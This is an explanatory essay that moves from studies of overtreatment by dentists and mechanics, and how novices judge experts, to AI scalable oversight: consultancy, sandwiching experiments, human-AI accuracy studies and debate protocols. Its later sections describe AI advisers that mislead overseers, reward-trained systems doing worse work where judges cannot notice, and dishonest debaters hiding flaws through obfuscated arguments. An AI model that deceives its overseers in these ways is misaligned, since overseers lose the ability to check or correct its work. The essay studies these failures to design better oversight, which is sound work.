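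Five shops made unnecessary repairs for insured customers, at an average total of €200.58. But most of the difference between insured and uninsured customers' bills came from working time. The 27 shops that listed their hours put down an average of 33 minutes for the job without insurance and 61 minutes for the same job with it. All the customers had the same information about computers, so ignorance alone cannot explain the higher bills.

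For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one patient to 180 Swiss dentists with the same X-ray. He had slight decay in the enamel of one tooth. Swiss guidelines and four dentists advising the study agreed that the tooth should not be filled. Fifty of the dentists he visited (28%) recommended treatment anyway. Each proposed between one and six fillings, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs, and together they proposed filling 13 different teeth.

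Some of these recommendations may have been honest mistakes, since the dentists disagreed even about which teeth to fill. But dentists with free time were more likely to recommend a filling. For each extra day that patients had to wait for an appointment, the rate of unnecessary recommendations was more than one percentage point lower. Dentists were also 17 percentage points more likely to recommend unnecessary treatment when the patient wore a hoodie and sneakers instead of a suit, according to The Journalist's Resource's *28% of Swiss dentists recommend unnecessary fillings*.

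The dental figures all come from one patient, and for ethical reasons the researchers could not send out a patient who needed treatment to see whether dentists would miss it. The studies therefore provide more evidence about overtreatment than about undertreatment, which may be the more dangerous of the two.

### Does it help to seem informed?

Balafoutas suggests that customers should try to look knowledgeable, such as by learning a few technical terms or pretending to have a doctor in the family. This fits the taxi results, but other experiments are less encouraging. In a German study of computer repairs that he and Kerschbamer later reviewed, customers who correctly named the fault paid the same as those who offered no opinion, while those who named the wrong fault paid about twice as much.

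Mentioning another expert didn't help much either. The Swiss patient sometimes told dentists that he had sent his X-ray to an online service for advice, but this made no significant difference. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues report in *On the value of second opinions* (2021) that telling a computer shop about another shop's diagnosis neither made a successful repair more likely nor lowered the price.

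Customers can still benefit from comparing opinions themselves. If the Swiss patient had picked three dentists at random and followed the majority, his chance of an unnecessary filling would have fallen from 28% to about 19%. The improvement depends on the dentists making their mistakes independently. If the other two had always repeated the first's recommendation, the risk would have stayed at 28%.

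### Goldman's novice

Sometimes experts disagree and the client has to choose between them. Suppose one specialist tells the hospital committee that its insulin program is safe, and another says it is dangerous. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can make a justified choice without first becoming an expert, and discusses five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

When the committee listens to the two specialists argue, it may not be able to tell whether their technical claims are true, but it can notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first specialist has greater expertise. However, a well-coached witness can also reply quickly and smoothly, and a novice may find it hard to tell fluency from knowledge.

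The committee can also ask how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman's worry here is about a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. He uses probability theory to show that their agreement is worth nothing. Suppose A and B are two experts who both call the program safe. The strength of this evidence is

P(A and B say safe | safe) ÷ P(A and B say safe | unsafe)
= [P(A says safe | safe) ÷ P(A says safe | unsafe)] × [P(B says safe | A says safe, safe) ÷ P(B says safe | A says safe, unsafe)].

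Suppose each expert approves 80% of safe programs and 20% of unsafe ones, and the committee starts out thinking the program is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A's approval raises the odds that it is safe to 4 to 1, or 80%. If B reached the same view independently, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if B always repeats A, both probabilities in the last bracket are 1, and the committee should stay at 80% however many experts repeat A.

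B's agreement adds nothing if B is just as likely to agree with A when A is wrong as when A is right, even if B is not a perfect copy of A. Goldman also points out that experts in the same field have often learned from the same people, so a novice should not assume that they are independent. Agreement among a few independent experts can be better evidence than agreement among many who share a source.

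Credentials and other experts' appraisals have much the same weakness. Institutions certify people who have mastered the methods and beliefs that the institution considers basic, so if a whole field is mistaken, its most distinguished members may only be skilled at repeating the mistake.

Next, the committee can ask whether either specialist has a stake in the answer. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Outsiders can often discover such interests easily, but both specialists may have them, and a bias shared by a whole field is much harder to see. An interest is also only a reason for suspicion, since the manufacturer's consultant may still be right about the program.

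Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice has for judging experts. Some claims that a novice can't judge when an expert makes them become easy to check later. Few people could work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

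Judging specialists by their track records works only for claims that eventually become easy to check. The committee can learn which specialist better predicts tomorrow's glucose readings. If the specialists disagree about how much kidney damage will occur over the next ten years, the committee has to decide long before anyone can know who was right. A good record with glucose readings is some reason to trust a specialist about kidneys, but the committee needs to know something about medicine to judge how much.

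### Can a jury choose rationally?

In 1998 the legal philosopher Scott Brewer argued that courts often cannot choose rationally between scientific experts who contradict each other. Judges and jurors with no scientific training cannot assess the science themselves. They can compare credentials, but both experts usually have good ones, and knowing which credentials matter takes some knowledge of the field. They could ask a third expert, but then they would need a reason to trust that one.

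This leaves the witnesses' manner as a way to choose between them. Brewer considered it a particularly bad guide when people will pay well for a convincing manner, as lawyers do. *Trials & tribulations*, an essay on science in the courts, quotes the US Supreme Court's complaint in 1858 that opposing expert opinions "may be obtained in any amount". Brewer concluded that a verdict based on choosing between experts this way is arbitrary even when it is correct. He thought courts owed the parties what he called intellectual due process, and proposed that whoever decides such a case should be trained in the relevant science as well as in law.

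As Goldman points out in reply, a juror may lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons to believe that the expert's reasons are good. Someone who knows no astronomy can rationally trust an astronomer who has correctly predicted the last ten eclipses. To choose between expert witnesses, a juror needs only evidence that one is more likely to be right, not certainty or an understanding of the science.

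Beecher-Monas (2000), in *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process*, argues that many US judges neglect the science when they decide which expert evidence to allow, and rely on convenient rules instead. She says that they therefore exclude evidence that scientists consider uncontroversial and admit evidence with no scientific basis. If she is right, some of the failures that Brewer worried about come from a lack of effort or training, and judges could do better without becoming scientists.

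Neither reply works for the hardest cases. We may never find out whether a drug caused a particular person's illness, so the witnesses may have no track record on such questions. If they are also equally qualified and each side is paying its own expert, the jury has little basis for choosing between them. Brewer's conclusion seems right for those cases, but not for expert testimony in general.

### From dentists to AI systems

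An AI system trained on people's approval is in some ways like a mechanic whose income depends on what drivers will accept, because the reward in both cases depends on what the customer notices. Taxi drivers in Athens cheated strangers on things the strangers could not check, and training could similarly teach a system to do worse work where its judges know too little to notice.

Developers can make an AI system's work nearly verifiable by recording everything it does, in more detail than any garage would. This would prevent the system from claiming work it has not done, which is the equivalent of overcharging. But an overseer with the record still wouldn't know whether the work was needed, just as a driver holding the old cooler doesn't know whether the car needed a new one. Verifiability also achieved little in the laboratory experiment.

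Liability worked better there, but it is harder to apply to AI. A patient cannot usefully sue a program but can sue the hospital or the developer, which gives them a reason to be careful. However, the patient has to discover the harm and prove what caused it. Liability works well for a failed car repair because the driver can see that the car does not start. It gives patients much less protection against a bad dosing rule, because the people harmed look like any other sick patients.

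Developers also choose an AI system's reward directly, so they could give it the same reward whichever treatment it recommends, like the garage that earns €30 on every repair. That would remove any incentive to favour expensive treatments, but also any incentive to find the right one. A human doctor might still look for the right treatment out of concern for patients, but developers cannot assume that a program has this concern.

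The loss of reputation as a safeguard may matter less than it seems, even though a new version of a program can behave differently under the same name. Reputation did little to discipline sellers in the laboratory, and AI systems can build up a track record much faster than people can. The taxi study needed 348 rides, whereas researchers could ask an AI system the same question thousands of times, changing only how much the user claims to know, and see whether the answers get worse for people who seem ignorant.

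Whoever checks an expert's work needs to know the right answer. Gottschalk and colleagues could count the unnecessary fillings because four other dentists had confirmed that the patient needed none. Dentists know more than their patients, but other dentists can check their work. Mechanics and most scientific witnesses also have peers who can check theirs. When an AI system's work is beyond every human's comprehension, no human can check it as those four dentists did.

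Other AI systems might serve as independent colleagues, but copies of one model are a poor substitute. Asking several copies can catch random slips, because their answers vary, but not a mistake they all make for the same reason, just as Goldman's guru learns nothing from his followers' agreement. Models from different companies are probably more independent, but they may have learned from much of the same material. If the system that wrote the insulin rules also reviews them, the hospital should treat its approval as little more than the author's opinion of its own work.

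## Questioning a single AI adviser that knows more

The AI system that wrote the insulin rules may be biased about them, but it also probably knows more about them than anyone else. The hospital committee could ask it why a rule lowers the dose for certain patients and when the rule might fail. The committee can also erase the conversation and ask again to see whether the answer changes, which is impossible with a human expert.

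Researchers study this kind of questioning through a procedure called consultancy. An AI adviser argues for one answer to a question, and an overseer who knows less can question the adviser before deciding which answer is right. In the usual version, the researchers assign the adviser an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

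An overseer who always agrees with the adviser scores 50% in the usual version of consultancy, and in open consultancy scores whatever the adviser would have scored alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used the usual version to test people on little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. People chose the right answer 51.25% of the time before the consultancy and 48.75% after it. Consultancy didn't help, but the score doesn't show whether people ignored the adviser or believed everything it told them, because either would give a score near 50%.

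Open consultancy is closer to how people normally use AI systems, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses it as the main comparison for debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used weaker AI models as judges. They did about equally well in both versions of consultancy when the adviser was right, but worse in open consultancy when it was wrong. A likely reason is that a model that chooses its own answer picks a wrong one mainly when that answer is plausible.

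In the original form of open consultancy, developers also train the adviser by rewarding it when the overseer finds its case convincing. The hope is that true answers are usually easier to defend, so the adviser learns to choose them. But when a false answer sounds better, this training rewards the adviser for choosing it, as can happen with models trained on human approval. The experiments below left out this training, which may have made their advisers less persuasive.

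### Putting the model between two groups of people

Measuring how well an overseer performs requires someone who knows the right answers, but oversight is most needed where nobody knows them. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which an AI model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only score the results at the end.

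Bowman and colleagues give the example of people with no medical training who try to get sound medical advice from a language model. They cannot ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. Doctors then judge the advice. If the non-experts fail, they can revise their method and try again, but the aim is to find a method that works on the first attempt, without correction from experts. People could then use it on questions that no expert can answer.

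That last step goes beyond the evidence. Errors that experts can recognise may be easier to find than errors that nobody can recognise, and sandwiching experiments can include only the first kind.

### People with a chatbot in 2022

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, with an answer key in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about a 5,000-word story that the chatbot had in full but participants could consult for only five minutes.

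| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the chatbot did about ten percentage points better than the chatbot alone and much better than they did without it. They reported several ways of questioning it. Some asked for specific facts before asking for an answer, and others restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately. For the stories, they asked for a quotation they could look up.

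The experiment was small, with five people and 100 questions for each task. The researchers left out one person per task who had done better alone than the model, because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. Excluding them is reasonable, but it makes it harder to notice cases where the model doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not. However, the participants' accuracy barely improved as they went along.

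More worryingly, participants were often confident in wrong answers. Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' answers into a vote weighted by confidence. On 84 exam questions the combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but was right only 81% of the time. The researchers saw participants accept plausible false claims and did not think the method was good enough for high-stakes use.

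### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

The participants may have done well without being good at judging the chatbot. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

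Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions. Guessing the other 60 would bring their score to about 55. Suppose also that a chatbot gets 65% right, both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't. If the person answers the 40 and accepts the chatbot's answers to the other 60, they will get 40 + 39 = 79 right. That beats what either would score alone, by margins not far from those in the real experiment, and it requires no skill at questioning.

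Now suppose a better chatbot knows everything the person knows and gets 51 of the other 60 right. The chatbot alone scores 91, and so does the person who uses it. The person's score has risen from 55 to 91, but the person has caught none of the chatbot's nine errors, so the higher score doesn't show that oversight worked.

The transcripts do not prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions probably lead to both more messages and more wrong answers, so longer conversations could have lower scores even if the questioning helped. The strategy also can't explain the results on the stories, where people had not read enough to know the answers and the number of messages made no difference. On the stories, participants could ask for a quotation and find it in the text, which is a modest certificate. Questioning an adviser may work much better when its answers point to something the overseer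 can check.

### Study 1: an adviser that is right three times out of four

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer themselves. In the first, 192 people recruited online answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. On their own they got 55% right, little better than guessing. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for as long as they liked. They knew it was usually right, and they had read tips based on methods that Bowman's participants found useful.

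Each person answered four questions, exactly three of which the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. People who questioned the model got 71% right, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting those earlier answers. Offering some of them a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

Half the participants also read arguments that the model had written for each of the two answers. This resembles what *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls double consultancy, in which a judge sees a case for each side but neither adviser replies to the other. These participants got 73% right and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference. When the model was wrong, though, people who had read both arguments were right more often. The researchers had not planned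 that comparison, so it needs repeating, but it makes sense that people find it easier to doubt an answer after seeing a case against it.

The participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was originally wrong. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had changed its mind and supported the right answer. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, outside help or no useful information. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. So participants seem to have exposed about one in five of the model's errors by questioning it.

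### Study 2: twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people far more time and let them check the adviser's claims online. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question they gave a first guess, read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it without AI. They knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were correct, as in the first experiment.

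Half of them also received six research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer. For example, it suggested checking a translation into Lojban by looking up the word that differed between the two options. Accuracy was 73% with the research questions and 74% without them, which was not a significant difference. The questions may not have been very good. Legal, medical and language experts reviewed those for the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

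Participants each did roughly 16 hours of research, but on average they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer without reading it. Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, but two others scored only 50% and 58%. The scores of people who had seen the answers were much closer together, as one would expect if most of them usually deferred to GPT-4.

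Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues discuss two biases that could have contributed. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They think confirming any part of an answer may have made participants more confident in it, even though a wrong legal answer, for example, can cite several real rules and misapply one.

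It can be reasonable to trust an answer more after looking for errors and finding none. Suppose 75% of answers are right, and research exposes 40% of the wrong ones without casting doubt on any right ones. Someone who finds nothing wrong with an answer should then be about 83% confident in it. Confidence in the exposed answers should drop to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. In the experiment it rose, so either the research turned up misleading evidence or people gave the evidence too much weight.

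The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from seeing GPT-4's answer first, because only ten people worked without it. If that was the main cause, hiding the answer until people have done their own research might help. Recchia and colleagues point out that this won't always be possible, because overseers can often guess what a system would say. The hospital committee, for instance, already knows the AI system favours the new insulin rules, because the system wrote them.

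They also caution that both experiments used two-choice questions and simple kinds of help, so the results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods such as debate.

### When the AI is better than the person

The loss of accuracy in the first study fits a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

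On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI system (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better (g = −0.54).

One group of researchers, using the same design for two tasks, found that people and an AI system together did worse than the AI system alone on one task and better than either alone on the other. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI system. If so, an overseer who knows less about the question than the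 adviser is also worse at judging when the adviser is wrong.

The experiments varied widely, and few resembled a long conversation with a modern chatbot. Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at the experiments from 2022 and 2023. On average, it also made no difference whether the AI system explained its answers.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think explanations may help if people can learn from experience which ones to trust. They reanalysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments in which people were told the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both, they tended to do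 better (g = 0.30), but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit. No study had directly compared people with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

Like the track records of human specialists, this kind of feedback helps only with questions whose answers become known soon enough.

### Counting the errors an overseer catches

An overseer's accuracy depends on both accepting right answers and catching wrong ones. Suppose an adviser gets 75 of 100 two-choice questions right. The table compares three overseers. The figures for the last one come from Recchia and colleagues' first study, scaled to 100 questions.

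| Overseer | Right answers accepted (of 75) | Wrong answers caught (of 25) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 75 | 0 | 75% |
| Checks with some skill | 65 | 10 | 75% |
| Participants in Study 1 | about 62 | about 9 | 71% |

The first two overseers are equally accurate, but only the second provides any oversight. The number of errors caught is not an adequate measure of oversight by itself either, because an overseer who flipped a coin would catch half the wrong answers but also reject half the right ones. The participants in Study 1 caught about 38% of the wrong answers and rejected about 18% of the right ones, so they could tell right answers from wrong to some extent. They would still have been more accurate if they had always deferred to the AI.

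As advisers improve, accuracy becomes an even worse measure of oversight. Suppose an AI adviser recommends 1,000 drug doses at a hospital and gets 990 right. An overseer catches all ten errors but wrongly rejects 2% of the correct doses. The overseer's accuracy is about 98%, while accepting every dose would score 99%. But if each error would have killed a patient, and each wrong rejection only means that a doctor sets the dose instead, the hospital should much prefer using the overseer to accepting every dose.

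A fair test of an overseer should measure both the share of wrong answers they catch and the share of right answers they reject, and compare them with someone who accepts every answer. Comparing overseers only with their own unaided performance, as many studies do, credits them with the adviser's knowledge.

The test also needs plenty of wrong answers. An adviser that is right 99% of the time makes about one error in 100 questions, which is too few to measure how often people catch its errors. Researchers can get more errors by telling the adviser to defend wrong answers, but those may be easier to spot than the ones it would make on its own. Collecting the adviser's own errors from a much larger set of questions is probably better. Researchers should not tell the overseers how common errors are in the test, since people who expect every other answer to be wrong will be more suspicious than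 they would be at work.

Even natural errors may be too easy a test of questioning. Many of the successes in Study 1 came from catching the model in a contradiction, and Recchia and colleagues warn that this would not work against a model that was consistently mistaken or good at deceiving people. Researchers would have to test questioning on advisers trained to mislead the overseer without contradicting themselves.

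## Debate in theory

An overseer may never catch an AI adviser that misleads without contradicting itself. Debate adds a second AI system that knows as much as the adviser and so might catch it. The overseer, acting as judge, then only has to recognise a flaw that one of the systems has pointed out, rather than find it alone.

In the basic game that Irving and colleagues proposed, both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements to the judge. One system's gain is the other's loss. Nobody assigns the answers, so both systems can give the same one and neither has to lie. Developers would train a model by having it debate copies of itself, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say this claim can only be tested case by case.

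### From a large code change to a version number

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes a single step, a call to a library (a package of ready-made code), and says that the library does not behave as the first AI claims. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one running on the live system.

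A human judge can settle the debate by quickly looking up which version is running, without having read the change, which the judge may not be able to follow. If the author is right about the version, that is also some evidence that the rest of the code is sound, because a reviewer trying to win would presumably attack the weakest point it could find. This evidence is very weak if the reviewer is bad at finding flaws.

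Debates stay short because they follow one line of argument. In Irving and colleagues' version, a system that drops its point for another loses the debate, so each system has to begin with its best point.

### What unlimited debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers to show how far this narrowing can go. Suppose one system, the claimant, says there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). It has to say how many are in each half of the range. If it says four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15, the challenger disputes the second figure. The claimant then says one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the challenger again disputes the second figure. Two rounds later the claimant is defending the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and the claimant loses.

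The claimant cannot avoid being caught by moving the error, because its counts for the two halves must add up to seven, so at least one of them is always wrong. Each round halves the range, so a count over the numbers up to a million takes only about 20 rounds. The judge only has to add the claimant's counts and test one number.

Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, debate lets a judge settle any question in the class PSPACE in a reasonable amount of time. These are roughly the questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomically long time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that the judge also needs to inspect very little. If the question depends on a million bits of data, around 20 can be enough. One debater writes out the whole calculation, the other points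 to a mistake, and the judge checks that one place.

Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. At each step of the prime-counting debate, the challenger has to know which half contains the error. That is easy for numbers up to 15 but impossible in practice for numbers with hundreds of digits. A real challenger may know that the total is wrong without knowing where the mistake is.

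### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which human debaters ran into this problem. They debated physics questions before judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easier physics question wrong, so the judges could follow an argument but could not work out the answer themselves.

At first, dishonest debaters did well by being evasive or vague, so the researchers made debaters set out their claims explicitly. They also used cross-examination, an idea from an earlier report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*. With AI debaters, the challenger can question a copy of its opponent that was saved earlier in the debate and doesn't know what has happened since. If the opponent has changed what it means by a word, the copy's answers will reveal it. With human debaters, who can't be copied, a teammate who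 had seen only the early part of the debate answered instead.

The researchers then found a tactic they could not stop, called the obfuscated argument. This is a false argument split into parts so that nobody, including an honest opponent, can find the flawed part.

The trick is easiest to see in logic. Suppose a debater defends a false statement F. It picks another statement, A, that nobody in the debate knows to be true or false, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, since A implies F only if A is false. An honest opponent knows that one claim is wrong but cannot tell which. The debater can keep splitting each claim in two in a similar way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false. An opponent who picks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

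Barnes and Christiano also give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater could say that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater would have to know where the factors are to know which claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factors are very hard to find, so failing to find one proves little.

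The obfuscated physics arguments were harder to deal with because honest arguments looked much the same. Two honest arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been laid out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know physics. One reader suggested a separate debate about whether an argument was obfuscated. That might help, but an expert's suspicion may rest on a feeling, gained from solving many physics problems, that the approach is messy, and the expert may be unable to persuade a judge even when that feeling is right.

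Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust such an argument only if checking parts of it at random would reveal a flaw if the conclusion were false. The argument therefore has to be either fairly short or robust enough that only a large number of flaws could make its conclusion false. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

### Writing out the whole argument

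One solution is to allow only arguments that the debaters can write out in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which the claimant writes out every step in a form that a person could check. The challenger reads the whole argument and points to a step that it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step, so a longer argument does not need more human judgements. An honest debater can win with about as much work as the problem itself requires, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

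One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. An AI system, the claimant, finds the trials, discards the flawed ones and combines the rest, recording its reasons as it goes. Because people disagree about what counts as a flaw, it also predicts their judgements, for example that 75% of people would find a discarded trial clearly flawed. If the challenger objects, a group of people examine that trial, and the claimant wins if the share who find it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

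A dishonest claimant could try to shift every predicted probability by too little for anyone to notice. In a review with 1,000 decisions, shifting each one by a tenth of a percentage point could be enough to change the answer. The proof therefore limits how sensitive the result can be. If every judgement shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows with K², so the protocol saves little effort when the conclusion is very sensitive.

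The main drawback is that the author must write everything down. In the software example, that would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer every reasonable objection in advance. Debate then loses much of its appeal, because the debaters can no longer skip the thousands of lines that nobody disputes. An AI system might also reach a conclusion through short reasoning of its own when the version that people could check is far too long to write.

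### Betting on the parts

In the paper with the code-review example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues present another solution, prover-estimator debate. The claimant, or prover, again splits its claim into smaller ones. The challenger, or estimator, states how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the disputed claim until they reach a claim the judge can decide. If the prover has the direction right, it gains more the further off the estimate is.

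Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to pick one part and will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover repeats the trick on that part, the estimate will be off by at most about one point. Obfuscation stops helping because the prover cannot exploit the flaw without knowing where it is.

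The protocol guarantees completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a prover with a correct argument can win whatever the estimator does, as long as the argument is stable and the prover can answer every claim that might come up. Soundness means that for any dishonest prover, some estimator wins on average without using vastly more computing power than the prover.

An argument is stable to degree ρ if, whenever each part has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. For example, if the conclusion is that most studies find a drug works, and two-thirds of them do, then ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance that the conclusion is wrong. If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10. A prover loses if its only correct argument is unstable, because the protocol cannot distinguish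 that prover from a dishonest one.

The main theorem in the original 2025 version was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities (how likely one part is to be true given the answers to others). The corrected definition, in the July 2026 version, uses the probability of each part by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors.

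The corrected guarantee still has weaknesses. It holds on average across questions, so the judge may reward the wrong side on a particular one. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its construction requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could carry it out. Training might still produce a good estimator, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The proof's bound on the computation the estimator needs also grows about eightfold with each extra part in a round, so the bound is useful only if the prover splits claims into a few parts at a time.

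### Checking papers at random

The same three researchers, with Jonah Brown-Cohen, then found a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The claimant splits its claim into parts and says which are true. If the challenger shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, the claimant loses at once. Otherwise, the challenger picks a part at random and makes the claimant defend it.

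Suppose an AI system doing social science says that an assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. It says that 66 of the 99 papers are sound and support the assumption. A majority is 50, so if the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support the assumption and the system has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one that was misreported, even if it knows nothing about the papers.

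If the judge cannot tell whether a paper is sound, the claimant has to defend the paper in the same way, with 99 smaller claims of which it says two-thirds are true, and then defend one of those, chosen at random, with 99 more. After three levels, the judge rules on a single small claim. If the original claim was false, the chance that the random choices lead to a lie at every level is at least ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 1 in 64.

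One run is therefore a weak test, but the debaters can repeat it. The probability that a dishonest claimant survives n runs is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 190 runs. An honest claimant wins every run if the judge makes no mistakes, so a single loss is enough to reject the claim. The judge makes about 190 rulings instead of checking all 99³ (970,299) claims at the bottom of the full argument.

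Doubly-efficient debate would need only one ruling from the judge here, but the debaters would have to go through all 970,299 claims. The new protocol requires more of the judge so that the debaters do far less work.

How well debate works depends on how much room for error the claimant leaves. The table assumes that the argument has the same form at all three levels.

| What the claimant says at each level | Chance of picking a lie at each level | Chance of catching it per run | Runs for 95% confidence |
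|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 parts are true, and a majority is enough | about 1 in 2 | about 1 in 8 | about 22 |
| 66 are true, and a majority is enough | about 1 in 4 | about 1 in 64 | about 190 |
| 50 are true, and a majority is enough | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all are needed | 1 in 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

In the last case, random checking takes about three times as many rulings as checking every claim at the bottom. To prevent this, the rules set a maximum sensitivity. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the chance of picking a lie at each level, so it is about 4 for the claimant with 66 papers and 50 for the claimant with 50 papers. If the maximum is 4, the second claimant loses immediately. When some parts matter more than others, the challenger can calculate how often to pick each one.

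This measure of sensitivity is the same as ρ in prover-estimator debate, so the two protocols work for the same kinds of argument. But Li and colleagues' guarantee applies to each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other one does. Unlike in the prime-counting debate, the challenger also does not need to know which parts are false.

### Human judgement as a black box

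Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. This means that it can ask what people would say about a claim but cannot make use of how they reach their answers. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the argument has d levels, and the final verdict may be wrong with a probability of at most ε. Then the number of questions about human judgement, m, must satisfy

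m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ.

With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and a 5% chance of error, m is at least 0.9 × 64, or about 58. The protocol's 190 is not far above that.

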